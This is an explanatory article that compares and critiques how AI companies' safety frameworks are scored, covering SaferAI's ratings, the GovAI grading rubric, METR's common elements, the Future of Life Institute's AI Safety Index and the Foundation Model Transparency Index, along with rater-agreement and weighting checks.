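| Average | 54% | 44% | 38% | 79% |

G42 has the highest average, but it could raise its score from 54% to 79% by adopting Microsoft's approach to risk owners and NVIDIA's approach to incidents. Stelling and colleagues do the same calculation for all 65 criteria, using the weights.

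| Dimension | Peer ceiling | Median | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% | 22 |

The overall ceiling, the average of the four, is 54%, three times the median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance may be weak mainly because AI companies haven't adopted practices that banks and nuclear operators have long used, such as risk committees and auditors. Risk analysis may be weak because nobody has yet worked out how to do some of it for AI.

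That explanation is plausible for the average scores but not for every criterion. A company needs no new science to promise that outside evaluators can publish their findings, yet the highest score for that promise is zero.

The ceiling uses the highest mark any company received on each criterion, so adding a company can raise it but never lower it. A ceiling from twelve frameworks will therefore probably exceed one from six of equal quality. Scoring errors also tend to inflate the ceiling, because the highest mark is more likely to be too generous than too harsh. In a company's total, generous and harsh marks can offset each other.

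A single company also might not be able to do everything the ceiling includes. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in model capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The higher-scoring companies outside this group may have found better practices, or they may find it easier to publish ambitious commitments because they face less pressure to carry them out.

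### Earlier ratings and newer frameworks

SaferAI has changed its scale as well as its evidence. It once scored companies out of 5 and reserved "strong" for scores above 4, according to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a LessWrong post. By July 2025 it was using percentages and 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). That month it rated all twelve companies' risk management "weak" or "very weak", according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. Anthropic scored 35%, Meta 22% and xAI 18%, each one or two points higher than in the later paper. The scores out of 5 cannot be charted with the percentages, but the July 2025 scores and the paper's are close enough to compare.

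The highest score in the paper is already out of date because it is for version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3, which removed its commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.1.

Anthropic had scored 50% on the criterion for halting development, which carries 3.25% of the total. If a new review cut this to zero and changed nothing else, Anthropic would lose 1.6 points and end up roughly level with OpenAI. The new policy may gain points elsewhere, so this is not a forecast of its score. But the one-point lead in the table does not show that Anthropic's current framework is the best.

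### Letter grades from experts

SaferAI's method does little to assess whether a framework would work. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) puts that question first. The rubric, published at GovAI when only four companies had frameworks, has seven criteria. Reviewers grade each from A to F, using 21 more specific indicators.

| Category | Criterion | What reviewers judge |
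|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it |
| | Robustness | Whether it allows for surprises and failed safeguards |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard the commitments are to meet |
| | Compliance | How likely the company is to keep them |
| | Empowerment | Whether the staff responsible have enough resources and independence |
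| Assurance | Transparency | Whether outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them |
| | External scrutiny | Whether third parties review the framework and how the company applies it |

The grades depend on how far the framework meets the criterion, how much it could improve, and whether the effort matches the stakes. An A means any further improvement would be marginal. A C means the framework meets the core of the criterion, but the effort falls just short of what the stakes require.

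Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply the rubric. Reviewers could run a survey, preferably with more than 20 independent experts, or a Delphi study with a workshop between rounds. They could also commission an audit, in which auditors interview staff and read confidential documents. An audit takes the most time and needs the company's cooperation, but only an audit gives graders inside information on compliance or empowerment. The paper illustrates the rubric with five made-up frameworks and does not grade any real company.

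Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade, because a framework with an F for credibility and robustness would not deserve praise even if it had an A for everything else. For reviewers who still want one, they suggest multiplying the three category scores instead of averaging them. A framework that scores 0.1 out of 1 for effectiveness and 0.9 for each of the others would average 0.63, but the product would be only 0.08. SaferAI's total is an average, so a company could score zero in one dimension and still reach 75% overall.

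The suggested formula also multiplies each category by a weight, but this would not change the order of the companies because the three weights combine into one number that scales every company's result equally. To make effectiveness count for more in a product, a reviewer would have to raise it to a power, for example by squaring it.

### Comparing frameworks without scores

METR is a research organisation that helped popularise safety frameworks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the same twelve companies as SaferAI's paper but gives no scores. It records which of nine elements each framework contains and quotes the relevant passages, alongside related requirements from the EU's Code of Practice and SB 53.

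| Element | Frameworks that contain it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights (the files that make up a trained model) | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that brings out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

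METR and SaferAI can assess the same text quite differently. METR counts xAI among the eleven companies that address the security of model weights. SaferAI gave xAI 0% for its security measures because xAI states only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards", although a bare reference like this arguably deserves 10% on SaferAI's scale. METR also lists Google DeepMind among the companies with conditions for halting development, while SaferAI gave the company 10% for its policy on halting.

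METR's design is the best starting point for someone who is drafting a framework or a law and needs to see how other companies have worded a clause. It is less useful for comparing quality, because all twelve companies pass on accountability, including both Anthropic, which scores 49% for governance, and Cohere, which scores 7%. SaferAI's scores are more useful to a company that wants to find specific gaps, or to an outsider who wants to repeat the measurement next year. The GovAI rubric suits a regulator that has to decide whether a framework is good enough and has experts and access to confidential documents.

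### Borrowed standards in a young field

Airlines and nuclear operators have had decades to learn how to manage their risks, partly from accidents, and AI developers have not. A low score may therefore reflect the industry's age more than the company's failings. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural, but they chose an ambitious standard to show how far current practice is from what people expect of other dangerous industries. They also argue that AI developers cannot rely on learning from accidents, because some of the harms could be global or irreversible.

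The objection is strongest for criteria that require numbers, because developers have no record comparable to an airline's data on engine failures over millions of flights. All twelve companies scored zero on the criterion for expressing risk tolerance as probability multiplied by severity.

But a company can choose a risk tolerance, such as no more than a 1% chance of a certain harm, without knowing the current chance. Lack of data makes it hard to show that the risk is below that limit. This is a good reason to be lenient about the proof, but a weaker reason not to set a limit.

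The criteria that require a numerical tolerance or threshold also account for little of the low scores. These five criteria carry 8.6% of the total weight. If SaferAI dropped them and spread their weight over the rest, Anthropic's score would rise from 34% to about 37%.

The choice of standard affects scores much more. In 2023, researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored companies' policies against 42 practices that the UK government had proposed, and the best company met 82% of them. The companies' published documents were different then, so the two results are not directly comparable. Even so, a score of 34% should not be read like a mark on a school test. The peer ceiling better answers the complaint about unfair standards, because every practice in it comes from another AI company.

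### Commitments without quality

A company can earn a high score for a bad policy. Suppose two developers publish equally precise capability thresholds for cyberattacks. One requires extra safeguards when its model breaks into a practice network in 20% of attempts, the other only at 90%. Both could get the same score for defining a threshold, although the second might release a very dangerous model without extra safeguards. Similarly, a company could get credit for hiring an outside auditor who lacks the expertise to find problems.

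Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and say that judging quality would require internal documents and data on whether safeguards work. SaferAI's scale measures more than whether a commitment exists, since detailed commitments score higher than vague ones, but a detailed commitment is not necessarily a good one. The criterion for justifying each pair of thresholds comes closest to testing quality, but it carries only 3.25% of the total.

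The objection holds, and it affects high scores more than low ones. If a framework doesn't mention an escalation procedure, a reader can be sure that the company has not publicly committed to one, but if it describes one in detail, the reader still needs an expert to judge whether it would work. A regulator could use SaferAI's scores to decide where to look first, and a panel could then apply the credibility criterion from the GovAI rubric to what the companies wrote.

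### Rewarding detailed text

Amazon has the highest score for security measures, 74%, for nearly three pages of text that name particular encryption standards. These criteria account for about 3 of Amazon's 18 points. As a large cloud provider, Amazon probably already had much of this material. A smaller company with equally good security might have written one paragraph and scored far less. A company that knows SaferAI's checklist can also write text to match it.

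Stelling and colleagues reply that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly, and that detail lets others hold a company to its word. This is a good answer where the detail amounts to a commitment, particularly one that California can enforce. Length alone also doesn't raise a score if the text doesn't cover the criteria.

A stricter rule would give high marks only where an outsider with access could check whether the company had done what it described. An auditor could check Amazon's encryption standards, for example. NVIDIA scored 75% for risk culture, the highest in the group, partly for regular safety drills, which an auditor could also check, and partly for "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work" of its staff, which would be much harder to verify.

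## Grading companies with an expert panel

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies partly on how they have behaved, which SaferAI's scores do not reflect. The latest edition, Summer 2026, came out in July.

### How the Institute makes the Index

The Institute sorts 37 indicators into six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release |
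| Current harms | 9 | Model benchmark results, privacy, safety incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | The four dimensions that SaferAI uses |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published model instructions, signed pledges, lobbying on AI laws |

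The Institute chose companies based on the Arena leaderboard's rankings of AI models on 11 April 2026 and whether each company was still investing in frontier models. It also required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model near the top of the rankings, but the Institute kept it for one more edition because the company was still investing heavily.

Institute staff then collected evidence published up to 3 June 2026, including system cards, policies, research papers and news reports. They also emailed the companies a survey to fill gaps in the public record. The Institute says the survey has 35 questions, though the sections listed on the contents page add up to 34. Sixteen questions are about whistleblowing, and the rest cover outside testing, companies' internal use of their own models, and safety practices.

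Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai (listed as Zhipu.ai among the Seoul signatories) answered the survey, although Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing section. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not reply. Not replying can lower a company's grade in two ways, because answering the survey is itself an indicator and the reviewers have less evidence on the other indicators.

The staff put the evidence into grading sheets, which fill 85 pages of the published report. The sheets also summarise relevant laws, including the Chinese rules that shape what Chinese companies publish. On 3 June the Institute sent the sheets to seven reviewers: five university AI researchers, the director of an AI governance centre at Oxford, and the founder of Encode, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. All seven volunteered, according to the Institute's two-page summary.

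Each reviewer graded the domains that matched their expertise, giving every company a letter from A+ to F. Reviewers decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute converted the letters to numbers, averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

The second average gives every domain the same weight, however many indicators it contains. If the reviewers weighted the indicators within a domain equally, each of the four governance indicators would make up about 4.2% of the total, and each of the ten information-sharing indicators about 1.7%.

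### From a whistleblowing policy to a governance grade

One of the four governance indicators is the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy. Institute staff, not the panel, rated each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, and gave 0 where they found no information. Most of the items come from international standards and an EU directive on whistleblowing, but four are specific to AI, including one on protection for employees who report breaches of a safety framework. The table shows the average for each group of items at the four companies that scored above 1.

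| Group | Items | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to report a concern | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Protection against retaliation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Investigations | 5 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Oversight of the system | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AI-specific protections | 4 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Overall | 29 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

The overall score is the average of the five group scores. Anthropic received 10 for letting employees exchange messages with investigators anonymously. On whether the company promises to acknowledge a report within seven days, Anthropic received 0 and OpenAI received 10.

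Google's score appears to contain an error. The company received 10 on each of the four AI-specific items, so its average for that group should be 10, not 9. Correcting this would raise its overall score to 5.8 and put it ahead of Anthropic. Google scores higher than OpenAI even though OpenAI publishes its whistleblowing policy and Google doesn't, because Google described its policy in the survey and a separate indicator covers whether the policy is public.

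The panel considered these scores alongside the other governance indicators, including the company's legal structure and its treatment of employees who raised concerns. The grading sheet describes a B as defined roles and accountability with minor gaps, and a D as weak governance with vague roles and few channels for reporting. The average grades were B for Anthropic, C for OpenAI, C- for Google DeepMind and D+ for Meta. Anthropic and Google scored almost the same on the quality of their policies, but their grades were more than a full letter apart.

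The other indicators explain much of this. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can choose a majority of the company's board. The reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which prevents someone from criticising a company. Under an arbitration ruling, a former Meta director who wrote a memoir about her time there faces a $50,000 fine for each breach.

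The reviewers also cited complaints of retaliation at Google. The company disputes two recent claims listed on the sheet, and a judge has dismissed one of them. Readers can recalculate the policy scores and find mistakes, but they can't tell how the reviewers got from those scores to a C- or how much these claims affected the grade.

### The grades and the reasons for them

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
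|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) |
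| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) |

In risk assessment, two reviewers found that OpenAI tested for the widest range of dangers, and another praised Anthropic's tests for misalignment, but both companies earned only a C+. According to the Institute, none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial, which measures how much an AI model helps people carry out a dangerous task, on the flagship model under review. Google DeepMind's sheet lists early results from an outside laboratory trial, though apparently on an earlier model. Almost no company had an independent review of its safety tests.

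The grades for current harms combine model benchmark results with real incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI had the strongest benchmark results, but the reviewers also considered lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's and Google's chatbots contributed to suicides. They criticised xAI over reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of others, including minors. Meta's record included a $375 million jury finding over children's safety.

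Anthropic's B- in this domain is the hardest grade to interpret. The reviewers praised its benchmark results and its limits on domestic surveillance, but criticised its military work, including a reported link to a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, reports that the strike killed around 120 girls. Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he didn't know how the military had used the company's system, but that such a use would not break Anthropic's rules because a person made the final decision. Readers who think a possible role in so many deaths should outweigh good benchmark results will find the B- too generous.

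The reviewers judged Anthropic's safety framework the most detailed, but one wrote that the company had "undermined safety frameworks across the board" by withdrawing its promise to pause unilaterally. Four companies had no framework. Of these, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, partly because they have dedicated safety teams, and DeepSeek and Mistral received an F.

Existential safety was the weakest domain. The reviewers found that even the three leading companies had no explicit safety strategy, but ranked them above the rest for their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer objected to relying mainly on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because finding a problem doesn't prevent it.

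Anthropic did best at sharing information because it was the only company to publish both its chatbot's system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) and a specification of how the model should behave. The reviewers considered OpenAI and Google DeepMind more hostile to safety regulation, even though their leaders have spoken publicly about AI risks.

### Why the letters don't add up to the score

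On the Institute's grade-point scale, Anthropic's six published letters give this average:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55

The Institute reports a score of 2.66 for Anthropic, which is higher than the average of its letter grades. This isn't necessarily an error, because each letter covers a band of scores and the Institute seems to round down to the bottom of the band. A C+, for example, would cover scores from 2.3 to just under 2.7. Anthropic's exact domain scores would then average 0.11 above the bottom of their bands. The other companies' scores fit this explanation too, as all nine companies have a reported score between 0.06 and 0.31 points above the average of their letters.

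The rounding rule also affects the overall letter grades. xAI scored 0.65, which is much closer to a D- (0.7) than to an F (0), but it gets an F. OpenAI scored 2.28, which is a C in the table but a C+ in the results section. It would get a C+ if the Institute rounded to the nearest grade.

The Institute also writes that no company exceeds a C- for existential safety, but the highest grade in its table is a D+. The sentence is true, but most readers would take it to mean that at least one company earned a C-. Krishan repeats the C- claim in his article. The Institute also writes that Anthropic leads five of the six domains. Readers can't confirm this from the letter grades, because Anthropic and OpenAI both have a D+ for existential safety. Publishing the domain scores to two decimal places would settle both points.

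### What expert judgement adds

SaferAI's method gives separate credit for setting thresholds and for acting on them. The Index reviewers assessed the two together for xAI, found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about releasing the model, and concluded that the thresholds were effectively non-binding.

Reviewers can also use a company's conduct to correct the impression its documents give. As written, Meta's whistleblowing policy is only a little weaker than OpenAI's, but Meta's treatment of a former director suggests employees should be cautious about relying on it. A checklist could include conduct too, but its designers would have to decide in advance how many points to deduct for a lawsuit or a dismissal. Reviewers can instead weigh the seriousness of each case and the strength of the evidence.

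Expert judgement also allows a fairer comparison between companies that work under different laws. A Chinese company may follow a government standard instead of publishing its own voluntary policy, so a search for voluntary policies would miss part of what it does. The grading sheets describe these standards, and each reviewer decides how much credit to give for them. The reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud little credit because they thought leaving existential safety entirely to the government was too passive.

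### What it costs

Reviewers who agree on all the facts can still give very different grades. Suppose a company's whistleblowing policy deserves an A (4.0), but its record of following it deserves a D (1.0). A reviewer who gives the policy 80% of the weight would grade the company 3.4, a B+. Another who gives it 20% would grade the company 1.6, a D+. The Institute acknowledges the tension between letting experts choose their own weights and keeping the grades consistent.

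Averaging reduces the effect of any one reviewer, but the Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. With six reviewers, for example, a C average could mean that all of them gave the company a C, or that three gave it an A and three gave it an F.

In their comments on governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, the reviewers treated a lack of information in different ways. Some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation there. A written rule for missing information would have made all the reviewers treat it the same way.

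The number of reviewers also affects how much one person's grade can change a score, and the Institute's description of its method doesn't give the number for each domain. If three people graded a domain and one of them changed a C to an A, the domain score would rise by 0.67 and the overall score by 0.11. With seven reviewers, the increases would be 0.29 and 0.05.

Academics may be more willing to give a harsh grade confidentially, since the company might fund their research or give them access to its models. But the Institute could publish the number of graders and the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming anyone, so that readers know which averages to trust.

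Expertise also can't make up for missing evidence. The Institute can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true.

### A campaigning publisher

The Future of Life Institute is not neutral. It uses the slogan "Fighting for a human future" on its home page and invites visitors to take action. In the two-page summary, the Institute says it wants the Index to put reputational pressure on companies. Axios points out that several reviewers are also well known for their concerns about advanced AI. The Index's web page quotes one of them, David Krueger, calling the lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

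The Institute's main safeguard is leaving the domain grades to outside reviewers, whom it selected for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It also searches for evidence on every company in the same way, prefers original documents to news reports, and asks reviewers to grade against a fixed scale instead of ranking the companies. It publishes the grading sheets and survey answers, and gives an address for corrections.

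These measures make it harder to favour a particular company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) notes that Elon Musk's company, xAI, received an F even though he was an early supporter of the Institute. The measures do less to limit the influence of the Institute's general outlook, because the Institute still chooses the indicators, gathers the evidence, picks the reviewers and writes the summary. Reviewers can share the Institute's views even if they have no ties to any company.

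The clearest problem is an indicator for endorsing the October 2025 superintelligence statement, which the Institute describes as its own. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be developed safely and strong public support. Among the leaders of the nine companies, only Z.ai's chief executive had signed. A company could manage its risks well and still think a ban was bad policy, so this indicator partly measures agreement with the publisher.

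This indicator probably has little effect on the overall score. If all ten information-sharing indicators had equal weight, the difference between an A and an F on this one would change a company's overall score by 4.0 ÷ 10 ÷ 6, or about 0.07 points. That is still more than the 0.01 points separating Z.ai from Alibaba Cloud. The Institute would lose almost no information by dropping the indicator, and would remove an easy reason to dismiss the Index.

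The existential safety domain has a much larger effect on scores. The Institute includes it even though, by its own account, leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address the subject. Without this domain, Anthropic would score between 2.85 and 2.93, a B- instead of a C+. The order of the companies would stay the same, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud might swap places. The Institute's decision to include the domain therefore lowers scores across the industry but has little effect on the ranking.

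Including the domain is also defensible. Several of these companies are trying to build AI that exceeds human abilities, and their leaders have warned that it could be catastrophic. A reviewer can ask how they would control it without sharing the Institute's view of how likely a catastrophe is. A reader who considers the danger remote can ignore that column and use the other five.

### How companies have replied

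Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the Index penalises open-source developers. Mistral releases its model weights so that customers can adapt the models and add their own safety controls. It also argued that it is itself a risk for a few companies to decide in private what is safe, and that open models are a check on that risk because outsiders can examine them.

The complaint has some merit. One indicator is whether a developer stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning (further training), and this is very hard to stop once anyone can download the weights. Krishan also notes that the top four companies are American and sell closed models, while the open-weight developers rank lower. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, told him that the top three might do better because they are American or because they are the richest and most experienced, but declined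 to guess which.

Open weights don't explain most of Mistral's grades. A company can release its weights and still publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy, but the Institute could find neither for Mistral. Z.ai also releases open models, and it finished above xAI, which Krishan describes as a closed lab. Even if every reviewer had given Mistral an A for existential safety, the area where its leaders disagree most with the Institute, its overall score would have risen to at most 1.0, a D.

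Other companies' replies to the previous edition, from December 2025, were less specific. Google DeepMind promised to keep improving safety as its models became more capable, while xAI sent what seemed to be an automated message, "Legacy media lies", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company shares its frameworks and evaluations and keeps strengthening its protections, according to The American Bazaar. None of these replies disputes a particular grade or piece of evidence, so they don't help a reader judge whether the Index is accurate.

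## Testing whether scores are reliable and comparable

A company can fairly dispute its ranking even when every fact in the review is correct, because other reviewers might have scored the same evidence differently, or slightly different weights might have moved the company up. Reviewers can check for these problems before they publish, and readers can run some of the same checks on published results.

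| Check | How to run it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Rater agreement | Two people score the same evidence without seeing each other's scores | They agree little more often than chance would produce |
| Company corrections | Send every company its results and record each change | Companies that reply gain more than the gaps in the ranking |
| Weights | Recalculate the totals with other weights that a reasonable person might choose | Companies change places |
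| Precision | Change one reviewer's grade slightly | Companies change places |
| Comparison with other benchmarks | Compare results for the companies that both cover, and trace where each got its evidence | Nobody can explain the differences, or the two agree because they share evidence |

### How often two reviewers agree

Percentage agreement is the share of judgements on which two reviewers give the same answer. Suppose two reviewers check whether each of 100 companies has promised to let outside auditors publish their findings.

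| | Second reviewer finds it | Second reviewer doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer finds it | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| First reviewer doesn't | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The two raters agreed on 92 of 100 companies, but for 90 of those, neither rater had found the promise. At least one rater found it at the other ten companies, and they agreed on only two of those.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by estimating how often the reviewers would agree by luck. Each reviewer says yes 6% of the time and no 94% of the time. If they gave those answers at random, they would agree on 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.7% of companies. Kappa is the improvement on chance, divided by the largest improvement possible:

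(0.92 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887) = 0.29

The same 92% agreement could be a good result if the promise were common. If both reviewers found it at 46 companies, neither found it at another 46, and they still disagreed on eight, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.84.

Kappa tends to be low when one answer is rare, even if the reviewers are careful, so it is best published alongside the full table. The basic version also treats all disagreements alike. On SaferAI's scale, a disagreement between 0% and 10% would count as much as one between 0% and 100%, so a scale like that needs a weighted version that penalises large differences more.

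Both statistics require reviewers to work independently. SaferAI's second pair of researchers reviewed existing scores instead of scoring afresh, and Stelling and colleagues repeated this process until few disagreements remained. This is a good way to catch mistakes, but people who can see a score are likely to be influenced by it, so the final agreement is weak evidence of what a fresh team would decide. SaferAI could test this by having someone score a random 100 of the 780 pairs from scratch. Only the Future of Life Institute can calculate how well its reviewers agree, because their individual grades are confidential.

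### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish agreement figures for their own index and let companies challenge the scores. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) set out to measure how much developers disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build products on. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each.

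| Domain | Indicators | Examples | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | Sources of training data, computing power, energy use | 9.2 |
| Model | 30 | Risk tests before release, risk thresholds, evidence that mitigations work | 13.8 |
| Downstream | 36 | Usage figures, bug bounties, protection for whistleblowers | 17.8 |

Each indicator comes with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good enough disclosure. One indicator is whether a developer explains which risk each of its mitigations addresses. The MIT team seldom found such explanations in company reports.

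The team contacted 23 companies. Seven agreed to fill in a report on all 100 indicators, down from 14 the year before. The team used human searchers and an AI agent to compile reports for six others it considered too important to leave out (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI). On average, the agent found information the human searchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on eight. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so people checked all its results. This was especially important for Anthropic, because the agent ran on the company's own model.

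Two team members then scored every indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 judgements, compared with about 85% in each earlier edition, and settled the other 138 by discussion.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of kappa. Before companies replied, the average score was about 31 out of 100. If both scorers awarded about 31% of the points, they would agree by chance 57% of the time (0.31² + 0.69²), and kappa would be about 0.75. That is good agreement, close to the best between two people in the MIT review, though the raw figure of 89% looks stronger because it includes agreement by chance.

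The average may also hide unreliable indicators. Two people will rarely disagree about whether a company has released its model weights, but they may often disagree about whether it has described its data in enough detail for someone else to reproduce them. Reporting agreement for each indicator would show which definitions need rewriting.

### What companies changed

Wan and colleagues sent all 13 companies their initial scores and the reasons for them, including the six that had not submitted reports. Companies had a week to send a first response, and many then exchanged emails or met online with the team. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.7 points, while AI21 Labs gained 19. A few of the changes came from the team scoring companies more consistently.

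These changes are large compared with the gaps between companies. Most companies finished between 26 and 46 points, so a ten-point change could move a company halfway across that range. Without this step, the published ranking would have been quite different.

The step also introduces a bias, because a company will probably object if it was wrongly denied a point but stay silent if it received one it didn't deserve. Corrections therefore remove more errors that hurt companies than errors that help them, and companies that reply benefit most. Reviewers can offset this by rechecking a random sample of the points they awarded.

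Some of the gains may also reflect new disclosures, since the team makes the final reports public. In 2024, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators this way. This is a success for an index that aims to increase transparency, but a review with a cut-off date would have to leave such disclosures out. Publishing each company's score before and after its reply would show readers how much the reply added.

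Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on how much effort companies put in. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all submitted their own reports, and the three lowest, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI, did not. Declining to take part may be a sign of secrecy, but one company said its team was too busy.

The team also disclosed a possible conflict of interest. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors, started a job at Google in October 2025. According to the paper, the scores were final by then, and a colleague independently reviewed his work.

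### What the 2025 scores mean

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Midjourney and xAI scored 14. The average was about 41. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. They published many test results, but often too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a test a model had already seen.

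As with SaferAI's scores, a high score doesn't show that a company's practices are good. The index sometimes gives a company a point for admitting that it lacks a piece of information and naming the supplier that has it.

The average fell from 58 in 2024, which Wan and colleagues interpret as a decline in transparency. Some companies probably did become less transparent. AI21 Labs, for instance, published its computing, energy and emissions figures in 2024 but not in 2025. But the team also changed which companies it covered and kept only nine of the 100 indicators the same. It made several of the others stricter because companies had been earning points for statements as vague as saying that a language model could do "text generation".

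Who prepared the reports may also have affected the scores. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) records that Anthropic and Mistral both submitted reports that year, but neither did in 2025. Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Anthropic's by only five, while Meta submitted reports in both years and its score fell by 29. The lack of a submitted report therefore does not by itself explain the falls, and the 17-point drop in the average cannot be read as an equal drop in transparency. A fairer comparison would use only the nine unchanged indicators and the companies in both editions, though nine indicators are too few to support broad conclusions about transparency.

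### Changing the weights

Giving every indicator one point is still a choice of weights. In the transparency index, the 12 indicators on how developers acquire data together count for more than twice as much as the five on risks. A reader who cares mostly about risks would want different weights, which might change the ranking. The invented scores below show how easily a ranking can change.

| Domain | Company A | Company B |
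|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | 70 | 50 |
| Governance | 40 | 60 |
| Transparency | 40 | 55 |
| Total with equal weights | 50 | 55 |
| Total with half the weight on safety testing | 55 | 53.75 |

Company B ranks first under equal weights, but Company A ranks first if safety testing gets half the weight. Both choices are defensible. Equal weights suit a reviewer who has no good evidence that one domain matters more. Another reviewer might give safety testing half the weight because it is the most direct way to find out whether a model is dangerous.

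Reporting the weight at which the ranking changes is more informative. If governance and transparency share the remaining weight equally, Company A moves ahead once safety testing carries more than about 47% of the total. Readers can then decide whether they would give safety testing more or less weight than that.

Reweighting also changes which company leads SaferAI's table. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 34% to 33% when the four dimensions are weighted equally. If risk identification and risk analysis each carried 30%, and risk treatment and governance each carried 20%, OpenAI would lead by 32.6% to 32.1%. Those weights are also reasonable, so the two companies are best described as level.

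If one company scores at least as well as another in every domain and better in at least one, it ranks higher under any set of positive weights. Reviewers can state these results with confidence and note that the order of other companies with close scores depends on the weights.

### When a lead is too small to mean anything

In the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, Z.ai scores 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87. Their published letter grades are the same in five of the six domains, but in governance Alibaba Cloud has a D- and Z.ai an F. Judging by the letters alone, Alibaba Cloud should score higher however the domains are weighted. With equal weights, it would average 0.68 and Z.ai 0.57.

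The scores can still be correct, because the Institute seems to round down to each letter. Z.ai would then have higher unrounded scores in some of the domains where the letters are the same, by enough to outweigh its lower governance grade. But readers can't see the unrounded scores, so they have to trust a ranking that the published letters contradict.

Even with exact scores, a lead of 0.01 would mean very little. Suppose two companies tie in five of the six domains, and five reviewers grade both companies on the sixth. Subtracting each reviewer's grade for the second company from their grade for the first gives +0.7, +0.3, 0, −0.3 and −0.4. These differences average 0.06, which becomes an overall lead of 0.01 after dividing by six domains. The first company would rank higher even though two reviewers graded it higher, two graded it lower and one graded the companies equally.

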